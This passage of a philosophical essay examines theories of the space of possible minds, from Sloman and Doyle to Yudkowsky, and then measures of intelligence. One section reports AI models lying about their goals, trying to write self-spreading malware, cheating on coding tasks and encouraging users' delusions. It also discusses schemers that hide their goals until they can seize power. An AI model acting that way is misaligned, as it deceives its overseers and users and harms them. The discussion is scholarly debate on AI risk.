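Half-formed mechanisms are a harder problem. Sloman mentions neural networks that experimenters evolved to control robots, some of which work well but seem impossible to understand. He leaves open whether requirements can always be divided into separate capabilities, each served by a separate part of the design. If an animal's nervous system has no distinct part for planning, there may be no definite answer to whether it has a planning mechanism. The gaps would then have vague edges, like the line between minds and non-minds that Sloman rejected, though a thermostat and a planner would still be clear cases on either side.

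### Design space and niche space

By the 1990s, Sloman was describing two spaces. *Design space* contains the possible designs for systems that behave, and *niche space* contains the sets of requirements a design might have to meet, such as a biological niche or an engineer's specification. He expected both spaces to have discontinuities.

The heating controllers suit different niches. In a garden shed, the owner may want only to keep the pipes from freezing, using cheap equipment that needs no clock and responds quickly to cold. The thermostat does this very well. In the family's house, the planner saves 40 pence because electricity prices change during the day. With a constant price, it would save nothing, because the house needs four hours of heating either way.

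Sloman wrote in 2008 that assessing a design could produce a structured description of its strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, like the more useful consumer reports, and need not produce a number or a total ordering of fitness. A report on the planner would mention the 40 pence, the slow response to open windows and the need for an accurate list of prices. It can also include many measurements. In 1996, Sloman listed speed, running costs, generality, precision, accuracy and adaptability among what someone with a practical aim might measure. He thought it "just silly" to argue about which performance criterion is correct, since scientists and engineers have different goals.

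On Sloman's account, the Turing test covers a tiny part of niche space. A machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely. When we assess a system also matters. Some mammals can find their mother's nipple and run with the herd soon after birth, but a human baby can't. The human design looks poor if we compare only what newborns can do, because its advantage is how much it can change by learning.

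Evolution generally doesn't provide a single score for animal designs. Comparing how many offspring two variants of a species leave can rank them within one fixed niche, but niches change. If foxes become faster, rabbits face new requirements, and changes in rabbits then alter the requirements for foxes. Sloman concluded that there is generally no unique answer to whether a change leads to higher fitness, because the new variant is better in some respects and worse in others.

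This is a little too strong as a reply to the family, who have to buy one controller and will rank them somehow. Their ranking is sensible, but it depends on their house and electricity prices as well as on the controllers, so the owner of the shed has no reason to adopt it.

### Doyle's definition of possible minds

In his 1984 paper, Sloman described the space of possible minds without defining its members exactly. Two years earlier, in *The Foundations of Psychology*, Jon Doyle had attempted to define the set of possible minds as "the set of narrowly realized theories", though he allowed that a science of minds might manage without a definition.

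For Doyle, a psychology is a precise theory of how a mind is organised, including the components of its states, such as beliefs or pains. A system realises the theory if its states fit that organisation. "Narrowly" means that the theory covers only what is inside the system. If two people each believe that their car is outside, but a thief has taken one of the cars, only one of them is right. A narrow theory can still treat their internal states as the same.

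The definition is extremely broad. Taken literally, it includes the thermostat, because the thermostat's states fit a very short theory. Doyle also wanted to study psychologies that nothing in our universe could realise, including those of machines that could compute more than any ordinary computer. He compared leaving out these psychologies to restricting mathematics to the integers.

Doyle's definition classifies minds by structure rather than ranking them by intelligence. He wanted any two minds with the same classification to be isomorphic, meaning that their parts could be matched up in a way that preserved all the relations between them. He was also interested in whether one psychology can be embedded in another, or fit inside it as a part. Embedding does provide an order, because if A fits inside B and B fits inside C, then A fits inside C. But the order is only partial, since neither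 the thermostat nor the planner fits inside the other. It is also an order of structure, not intelligence. Adding a store of memories that the planner never uses would produce a larger psychology, but not a more intelligent one.

Doyle also discusses psychologies that serve as norms. A mind can fall short of a norm by being too weak, but he also counts "unavoidable supercompetence" as a failure. An example would be a chess program for beginners that can only play perfectly. Such a norm is much like one of Sloman's niches, because it measures how well a mind suits a purpose.

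Doyle's definition doesn't require gaps between minds, however. For example, a theory might include a rate at which memories fade, and changing that rate slightly would give a slightly different mind. His account therefore supports Sloman's view that possible minds have no inherent ranking, but not the claim that the space of possible minds is discontinuous.

### Profiles and architectures

The multidimensional view avoids a single ranking by giving each mind a profile of abilities. Luc Beaudoin, who completed a doctorate under Sloman and introduced the term "meta-management", argues in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* (2026) that a profile only describes a mind's performance, which its architecture explains. Two systems could get the same score on a planning task even if one compared possible futures and the other relied on statistical regularities it had learnt, just as the two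 multiplication programs gave the same products.

Two systems with the same mechanisms can also perform differently, because one is attending to something else or retrieves a different memory. Beaudoin therefore uses performance with some care as evidence about an architecture. Beaudoin is also kinder to the other views than Sloman was in 1984, accepting that a doctor may need a yes or no about whether a patient can consent to treatment, that test scores can be useful summaries, and that many differences between architectures are quantitative, such as working memory capacity. But like Sloman, Beaudoin does not treat a missing mechanism as a low score.

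A critic could reply that we only need more dimensions. If we gave every system a 1 or a 0 for each mechanism, the architectural view would become a multidimensional view with a longer list of dimensions.

Such a list is possible and could even include the connections. Ten mechanisms have 90 possible one-way connections between them, and each could have its own 1 or 0. But the entries wouldn't vary separately, as the abilities in a profile are supposed to. In one of Sloman's examples, an operating system always runs each program to the end, so the number of priority levels for interrupting programs is undefined. That entry has a value only if another entry is 1. Small differences between two lists can also have large effects. Changing a single 0 to a 1 might turn a thermostat into a planner, whereas two systems with nearly the same test scores will perform much the same on those tests.

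The critic is right that the architectural view can be written as a list of numbers. It differs because its numbers describe parts and connections, and because we can use them to predict what a system will do in a situation nobody has tested. If we can't, the architecture explains very little. Saying that an animal plans because it has a planning mechanism only restates the observation, unless we also know how the mechanism works and what else its presence would imply.

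Beaudoin finds a stricter standard in the work of Allen Newell, a founder of AI who wanted a single set of mechanisms to account for memory, learning, problem-solving and other abilities. Newell's main example was Soar, a program that sets a new subgoal whenever it gets stuck and stores what it learns from resolving that subgoal. A mechanism added to Soar to explain one task also has to work with the rest of the program, so it can fail in places its inventor didn't consider.

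### Testing claims about the space

We can test claims about a particular system without a scale of intelligence. For example, to find out whether a heating controller is a simple thermostat, we could swap the hours when energy is cheap and expensive without changing the temperature. A thermostat can't respond to price, so if the controller changes its schedule, it must have some other mechanism.

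The controller might not be a planner, however. Like the multiplication table program, it could have a stored answer for every list of prices its maker expected. We could usually find out faster by opening the controller and disabling parts of it than by trying unexpected prices.

Animals and people are much harder to examine in this way. Sloman thinks a creature's architecture is an empirical question, but he admits that its behaviour and physical structure won't always give a clear answer, and that there are "no guaranteed tests for correctness". His theory does make some connected predictions. Apprehension and relief, for example, require a mechanism for thinking about what might happen. If insects have only reactive mechanisms, they can't feel either, though they could still have simpler reactions to danger. Evidence that an insect compares possible actions before acting would remove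 this reason for thinking it can't feel apprehension.

For the larger claim about the whole space, Sloman recommended looking for major discontinuities in evolution and comparing the designs and requirements before and after each one. He warned that merely simulating evolution might teach researchers nothing about the options, even if it produced impressive creatures. Researchers could also build two versions of a system, one with a mechanism and one without, and see which tasks only one can do.

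A single clear case, such as the contrast between the thermostat and the planner, is enough to show that the space of designs is not smooth everywhere, but not how many discontinuities there are or how much most of them matter. In 1996, Sloman wrote that little was known about the space of possible architectures, and in 2010 he still thought that researchers lacked good concepts for describing and comparing designs. He thought the example of software made the discontinuities obvious. But programmers deliberately divide software into separate parts, partly so that they can understand it, and that reason doesn't apply to the evolution of brains. Software may therefore make the gaps look cleaner than they are in animals. Sloman expected his own three layers to turn out "grossly over-simplified" as people learned more about brains and robots.

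## How did the variety of possible minds become an argument about AI risk?

Sloman hoped that studying possible minds would help explain how minds work. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the variety of possible minds to warn about the risks of AI. He argued that people predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place, and that this could fail disastrously because an AI may be nothing like a person.

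Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the argument as a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008 and contains it under the title *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. A blog post from June 2008, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, gives a shorter version. Together they make an argument in five steps:

1. All human beings share one basic brain architecture.
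2. Human minds therefore fill only a tiny region of the space of possible minds.
3. "AI" covers a vastly larger region, so AIs are not a natural class, meaning a group whose members are alike enough that studying some of them tells us about the rest.
4. People predict one another by imagining what they would do in the other person's place, which works because the other person's mind is built like theirs.
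5. What people want, or would do, is therefore no guide to what an AI will want or do.

For the first step, Yudkowsky relied on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. If an ability needs ten independent genes, and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so any one of the genes would rarely help its carrier. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has the genes for it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky thought human minds were alike in the same way, and mentioned that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise.

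He illustrated the second step with a map. A tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map is "minds-in-general". The map lies inside a larger space of optimisation processes, which steer towards some outcomes rather than others, with or without a mind. Natural selection, for example, produces eyes and wings without a mind.

On the third step, Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. He added that having a word for AI is "like having a word for everything that isn't a ...".

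The petunia is a weak example. In the comments on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Phil Goetz objected that ATP synthase is only a building block. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz still agreed that the space of possible minds is very large. His objection fits the architectural view, since the same building blocks can make very different things.

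The fourth step has some experimental support. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects insisted that God could be in many places at once but, when retelling stories about God, described someone in one place doing one thing at a time. Other subjects made the same mistake, though less often, about an imaginary computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. People evidently imagine human-like minds even when they believe they aren't. The study doesn't show how wrong they would be about any particular AI.

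Yudkowsky did not conclude that AI is unpredictable. No general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it even does multiplication, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, an engineer can say that a bridge will carry 30 tons without a theory of every structure that could span the river. Yudkowsky worried that AI developers would instead combine pieces that seemed to work, without understanding the whole, and then trust the result to be friendly. He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was survivable if the developers recognized that they didn't know how.

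### Forty yes-or-no features

The 2008 post adds a counting argument. Yudkowsky considers only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits (125 gigabytes) fits on an ordinary memory stick, but there are 2 to the trillionth power different strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. So a claim that all minds do something has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advised against saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

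The argument is easier to check with smaller numbers. Suppose a mind's design consists of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it makes plans or can get bored. Those answers can be combined in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. If every combination is possible, the claim that all minds can get bored is false for half of them, about 550 billion. A more cautious claim, that no mind combines 20 particular features, still has 1,048,576 exceptions.

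But not every combination of features is possible. Suppose one feature is making plans and another is comparing today's planning with yesterday's, as the self-monitoring heating planner did. A mind that doesn't plan can't compare its planning, so a quarter of the combinations describe no possible mind, which leaves about 825 billion. The claim that every mind that compares its planning also plans is true of all of them, even though each one is a chance for it to be false.

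A reader of the post found a more striking case. No mind that a trillion bits can specify can tell, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops, because Turing proved that no program can do this. Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases by limiting his claim to "almost any kind of logically consistent property". Though sensible, this restriction makes the huge number less useful, because we have to study how minds work, rather than count bit strings, to find out whether a property is consistent with being a mind or with being a very capable one.

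The number of possible minds also depends on what we count as a different mind. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind with a favourite number and repeatedly changing that number to the next one. Another of his proofs adds a slightly longer delay after each step of a computation. The proofs are valid if any difference makes a new mind, but a difference in favourite number alone gives no reason to worry about AI risk.

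In the small version, suppose that 20 of the 40 features make no difference to anything a mind does. Then there are only about a million distinct minds, and we have counted each of them about a million times. Some minds may also be counted more often than others. If a simple design needs only 10 of the 40 digits, about a billion strings describe it, while only one string describes a design that needs all 40. Someone who picked strings at random would pick the simple design far more often.

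### From possible to likely

Suppose all humans have the same answers to 30 of the 40 questions and differ on the other ten. Then 1,024 of the possible designs are human, or about one in a billion. If developers chose each feature of an AI by tossing a coin, they would almost never get a human-like mind. But nobody builds an AI that way, and the odds are much higher if the method of building it favours the human answers. The table assumes that the 30 features are chosen independently.

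| Chance that each feature matches the human one | Chance that all 30 match |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The number of possible designs is the same in every row, but the process that selects among them changes, and the count doesn't measure that process. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states that we should expect the more numerous kind of outcome only if we have no strong reason to expect the rarer kind.

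*Counting Arguments and AI*, by SE Gyges, compares these arguments to a familiar mistake about evolution. Creationists calculate that hardly any of the possible arrangements of a protein's components would work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen without a creator. The calculation may be right about proteins assembled at random, but natural selection keeps the arrangements that work and builds on them.

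Machine learning provides another case. Suppose a neural network has learned from labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and we show it 20 new ones. Of the 1,048,576 ways to label them, only 21 contain at most one mistake. Counting would lead us to expect a poor result, yet trained networks often do very well on new pictures. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use a similar comparison in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue against a narrower claim, that AIs are likely to become schemers because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals until it can seize power. One reply is that researchers spent years finding methods that make networks work on new examples, and they don't yet have equally good methods for preventing scheming.

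These criticisms refute the idea that the size of the map measures how strange the next AI will be, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He warned against generalising about all minds, and did not say that we should pick an AI's design at random from the map.

Yudkowsky's best defence is that the burden of proof lies with people who expect a friendly AI. They are predicting that developers will hit a small target, so they need to explain how. The table supports this argument. Raising the chance of each feature from 50% to 90% makes a fully human-like mind about 45 million times more likely, but it remains unlikely. So it isn't enough to show that training favours human features. We also need to know how strongly it favours them and which features matter.

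A strange mind is also not necessarily a dangerous one. Yampolskiy notes that someone could create a system with no goals of its own, which wouldn't be very motivated to accomplish anything. To show that strange AIs are dangerous, we need a reason to think that many of them would cause harm. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who used economic theory to argue that intelligent machines will want to acquire resources and protect themselves. Doing so is useful for almost any goal, however odd.

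But this is a generalisation about minds, roughly the kind that Yudkowsky told his readers to resist. He could say that it covers most minds that pursue goals, not all minds. That seems reasonable, but the generalisation then depends on an argument about what goals require, and that argument would be equally good if there were only a hundred possible minds.

### The size of the space and its structure

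Like Sloman, Yudkowsky treats human minds as one small group among many possible ones and thinks it risky to judge a system by how human it seems. He also ends his post by recommending that people discuss what results from a mind's "particular constituent makeup", which is close to the architectural view.

The resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky got the idea from Sloman. He names no source from the 1980s in the 2008 post. Yudkowsky (2002) had already written about "minds-in-general" in a paper on general intelligence, where he named the work of Tooby and Cosmides as his framework.

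Sloman wanted researchers to map the discontinuities in the space of possible minds, whereas Yudkowsky mainly needed the space to be very big. Yudkowsky's map has almost no internal structure apart from circles around humans and their relatives. Its outer edge separates minds from mindless processes such as natural selection, the sort of single boundary Sloman had rejected. Yudkowsky's chapter even puts amoebas, village idiots and Einstein on one range of intelligence.

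Later writers combined the two approaches. Yampolskiy took up Sloman's task and treats all minds as software, so that each corresponds to a number. He expects that studying them will reveal the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of people. Shanahan described the space of possible minds with two axes, one for how human-like a being's behaviour is and one for its capacity for consciousness. This leaves room for beings that are conscious but utterly unlike us.

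We would also need to know the structure of the space of possible minds to turn Yudkowsky's warning into a forecast. If training always leads to a few small regions of that space, the rest hardly matters for the AI that companies will build.

### Does training on human text keep AI close to us?

Yudkowsky wrote his chapter before companies began training large language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Such training might select for human features, as Pope argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expected real AI systems to occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, near human ones. He pointed out that real data with many dimensions usually fill only a small part of the space available to them. Photographs, for example, are a small fraction of the possible arrangements of coloured dots, almost all of which look like static.

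In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. This would explain some odd mistakes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an AI assistant's psychology as if it were a person's, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that the size of the space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

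Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). According to Amodei, models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human writing, whereas the older theory of AI risk assumed that an AI would pursue one narrow goal. In a reply reproduced in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky denied that the theory assumed this.

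Other people think the difference in training matters more than the shared text. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space. He argues that natural selection shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world, and that companies optimise AI models in a fundamentally different way. This is a better argument for the strangeness of AI minds than counting possible minds, because it concerns the process that selects the designs.

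Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also argue from the process that produces a mind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the economist Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, their main claim is that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, evolution favoured people who had many children, but people later invented contraception. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might pursue aims its training was not meant to give it because there are many ways to perform well in training. This is still a kind of counting argument, but it covers only the minds that training could produce.

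On another page of the website, they consider whether learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to care about the things people care about, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare this to a million monkeys with typewriters trying to produce the works of Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the monkeys' spelling makes success astronomically more likely, but it remains astronomically unlikely. The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because the dispute is about how much human text improves the odds. It might move an AI from the first row of the table to the second, or to the fourth.

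Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the multidimensional view to values. They deny that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time must be 95% nice. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that alignment, the match between an AI's aims and what people want from it, "is not a single spectrum with one dimension of variance". For example, a very powerful AI might share every human value except the preference for novelty and still create a future that nobody would want.

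Yudkowsky and Soares present their evidence that current models have alien drives in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Their examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 lying about its goals and trying to write self-spreading malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. They find the last of these especially revealing because the models will say that such encouragement is harmful when asked about it in general terms.

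In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that all these behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien". People blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and they often do things they know to be wrong. This is a good answer to those cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares also give stranger ones. Conversations between language models can turn into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them from threats, a mistake that is harder to imagine a person making.

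Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, because natural selection can change only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts all the connections in a network directly, much as learning changes a brain. They argue that someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to think so too. But that person starts life with a human brain, as Yudkowsky emphasises in his first step, and a neural network doesn't. The example shows that training can be predictable when teacher and pupil share an architecture, but the dispute is about whether it is predictable when they don't.

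The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He thinks early training on human text probably gives models human-like concepts, including honesty and helpfulness. Evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. AI developers may have an easier task because later training can use concepts their models already have, although an AI could still understand honesty perfectly well and not care about it.

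Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence for their view, but don't count good behaviour as evidence against it. He hasn't yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a really strange goal. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look alien if we understood them properly.

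The persona model doesn't rule this out, because a human-like character could depend on very different machinery. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should ask what chooses the "mask" an AI wears, not just what the mask is like. The machinery may make little practical difference if an assistant's character stays the same in every situation it meets. But if the machinery can switch to another character under unusual conditions, people who reason about the assistant as a person will be wrong when it matters most. As with the two multiplication programs, we can't tell from ordinary use which is true.

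An AI's resemblance to people also doesn't settle whether it is safe. One reader of Barnett and colleagues remarked that a superintelligent human might also be a disaster, because people don't all want the same things. Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives could be safe if it reliably followed instructions and refused opportunities to seize power. Image-recognition systems make mistakes that no person would make, but many are reliable enough to use. Carlsmith would still prefer not to depend for long on AIs with alien motives behaving safely. If AIs are smarter than people and have strange drives, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down power over us.

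## Can minds that differ in many ways still be ranked by power?

Carlsmith's warning concerns AIs that are smarter than people, so it assumes that someone can rank the two. Yudkowsky assumes this as well. Although he stresses how widely possible minds vary, he also draws very different minds on one line. The line in his 2008 blog post *My Childhood Role Model* starts with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein, all near the left-hand end, and then continues a long way to the right. (A similar graph in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later drew an attack from the writer Kevin Kelly.)

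Yudkowsky could say that minds that differ in many ways can still be ranked on one line, because their place on it depends on what they can achieve, and very different designs can achieve the same thing. This works only if we can measure achievement without referring to design.

### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the line to correct what he considered a parochial view. Because we deal only with other people in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought the distance between those two was tiny "in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He imagined things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, far to the right of both.

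The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about Jupiter Brains at twelve, though he admitted that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. Science fiction may help people imagine that the line continues past Einstein, but it isn't evidence of where Einstein belongs on it.

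One reader of the post pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning a mouse is close to Einstein. Another rejected the idea of a single scale. Anna Salamon suggested that two scales were involved, one for how much effort it takes to design a mind and one for how much the mind can accomplish. The gap in design effort between chimpanzees and people is far bigger than the gap between any two people, because evolution took so much longer to produce it. It is less obvious that the same is true of the gap in accomplishment. Yudkowsky called that a fair point but doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as his readers thought.

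Differences in design don't put minds in order. An octopus's brain differs greatly from both a chimpanzee's and a person's, but that difference doesn't determine whether the octopus belongs to the left of the chimpanzee or to the right of Einstein. So Yudkowsky is using one scale when he puts Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains are alike, and another when he puts a Jupiter Brain far ahead of both.

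### Order and distance

Hofstadter and Yudkowsky agreed about the order of the minds on the line but disagreed about the distances between them, which the order doesn't determine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimpanzee can solve 10 of the problems on some long list, the village idiot 10,000 and Einstein 100,000. If we subtract, Einstein is about nine times as far from the village idiot as the village idiot is from the chimpanzee. If we count factors of ten instead, the village idiot is three from the chimpanzee and only one from Einstein. With the same facts, Hofstadter would be right on the first scale and Yudkowsky on the second.

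The two scales suit different purposes. Design effort is more useful for estimating how long AI developers will need to get from the village idiot to Einstein, while accomplishments are more useful for estimating what an AI could do once it got there.

Yudkowsky was wary of measuring intelligence by accomplishments, however. He imagined two clones of Einstein with the same education until age 23. One then goes to a lunatic asylum and the other does physics. The physicist would look far more intelligent on a graph of historical achievements, even though the two had many of the same ideas. A measure of a mind's power therefore needs to separate what the mind contributes from luck.

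### Measuring results in bits

When the commenter rejected the scalar view, another reader asked for a better way to specify how effectively a system steers its environment into particular future states. Later that year, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a number for this, which he called optimisation power. It expresses how far a system can push outcomes towards those it prefers, whatever its design. We list all the possible outcomes, count those that the system would like at least as much as the one it achieved, and calculate

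bits of power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives 2 bits to a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, because two of the eight are at least that good. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits, and one in the best millionth as about 20. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book at random, which would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

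Whether the thermostat or the planner gets the higher number depends on what the family wants from its heating. The family wanted the house warm at six o'clock as cheaply as possible, and there were 64 possible schedules. The planner's schedule cost 60 pence, and only three schedules are at least that good, so it gets log₂ (64 ÷ 3), or 4.4 bits. The thermostat's cost £1, and 18 schedules are at least as good, so it gets 1.8 bits. But if someone is at home all afternoon and wants the house to reach 20°C as early as possible, whatever it costs, the thermostat scores higher, because its schedule warms the house by three o'clock, the earliest possible time, and the planner's takes until six.

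| What the household wants | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Warm at six, as cheaply as possible | 1.8 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Warm as early as possible | 3.0 bits | 1.5 bits |

So we need to know whose preferences to use. Yudkowsky's definition uses those of the system itself. If we treat the thermostat as preferring early warmth and the planner as preferring cheap warmth, the thermostat scores 3.0 bits and the planner 4.4. But these scores measure success at different goals, so the family can't decide which one to buy by picking the higher score.

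The economist Robin Hanson raised the related problem that we might explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. A broken controller that never turns on the heating achieves the cheapest of the 64 outcomes. If we assume it wants only to save money, it scores 6 bits, more than the planner. Yudkowsky replied that we should attribute preferences to a system only when they help us predict what it will do. "It is always off" predicts everything the broken controller does, so we have no reason to say it wants anything. He also accepted that some processes have no consistent preferences to measure. In evolution, for example, one variant of a gene may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

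The number also depends on how we count the outcomes, or more generally on the *measure*, which assigns a size to each set of outcomes. If the family ignores the timetable and records only how many expensive hours and how many cheap hours of heating it paid for, there are 16 possible outcomes. The planner then scores 4 bits and the thermostat 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.6 bits to 2.

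The planner still comes first, and no other way of counting outcomes could put the thermostat ahead. Every outcome at least as good as the planner's is also at least as good as the thermostat's, so the planner's target lies inside the thermostat's and can't be larger. For one task with agreed preferences, then, changing how we count can change the distances between minds but can't reverse their order, so measuring in bits doesn't settle how far Einstein is from the village idiot.

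### Big scores for easy tasks

The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that the size of the target is a poor guide to the power of the mind that hits it, because a tiny target in an enormous space may be trivial to find, while a larger one in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find. For example, a program searching for the lowest point in a smooth bowl with a trillion positions would find it by always stepping downhill, and would score 40 bits. A burglar who opens a safe with 1,024 possible combinations on the first try, with no clues, would score only 10.

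Yudkowsky answered that we shouldn't confuse the power a system exerts with how hard the problem seems to us. Once IBM's programmers had built the chess computer Deep Blue, they could win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to find the moves. He thought we should compare its power with Garry Kasparov's. Legg was unconvinced, because Yudkowsky had offered the number as a measure of a mind's power, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

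Legg's objection is a good objection to a score for a single task. Yudkowsky partly avoids it by distinguishing power from intelligence. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful, but he must be very intelligent if he can still shape the world as he wants. The program that walks downhill is efficient, but it isn't cross-domain because it works only in smooth spaces.

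This brings back the problem of weights, because someone has to decide how much each domain counts. They also have to decide how much efficiency counts. Suppose one system produces 30 bits using ten units of computing and another produces 20 bits using two units. The first is more powerful, but the second produces more than three times as many bits per unit.

### A score over all environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher, had already proposed a way to choose the weights. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Yudkowsky thought well of definitions like this. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he complained that definitions in dictionaries and psychology were "mere black boxes containing human parts", but said that some AI researchers did better.

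In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. One of their environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so every player has the same goal.

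An agent's score is the sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but we don't take it seriously. An agent that expected 58 would usually score badly on this measure.

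Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a very basic learning program ranks above Deep Blue. The program records which actions have earned the most in the past and usually repeats them, which helps at least a little in almost every environment. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is only one environment, and its weight is small because it is fairly complex. Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

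The two imaginary minds, one good at navigation and the other at language, can serve as agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, A earns 0.9 in a navigation environment and 0.2 in a language environment, while B earns 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose these are the only two environments, and their complexities are 2 and 5. Navigation then has a weight of 2^−2, or 1/4, and language 2^−5, or 1/32. A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.231. The last row swaps the complexities.

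| Complexity of navigation | Complexity of language | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.231 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.163 |

A is almost twice as intelligent as B in the first row but about half as intelligent in the second, even though the agents and their rewards in each environment are the same in both rows.

### Which computer measures complexity?

Complexities can change in this way because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The navigation environment might take 2 bits to describe and the language environment 5 on a machine with built-in instructions for maps, while a machine with a built-in dictionary might reverse those lengths.

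Mathematicians usually consider this harmless. Any such machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any description. An extra 20 bits hardly matters when compressing a file of a billion bits. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure is biased unless the reference machine is constrained in some way.

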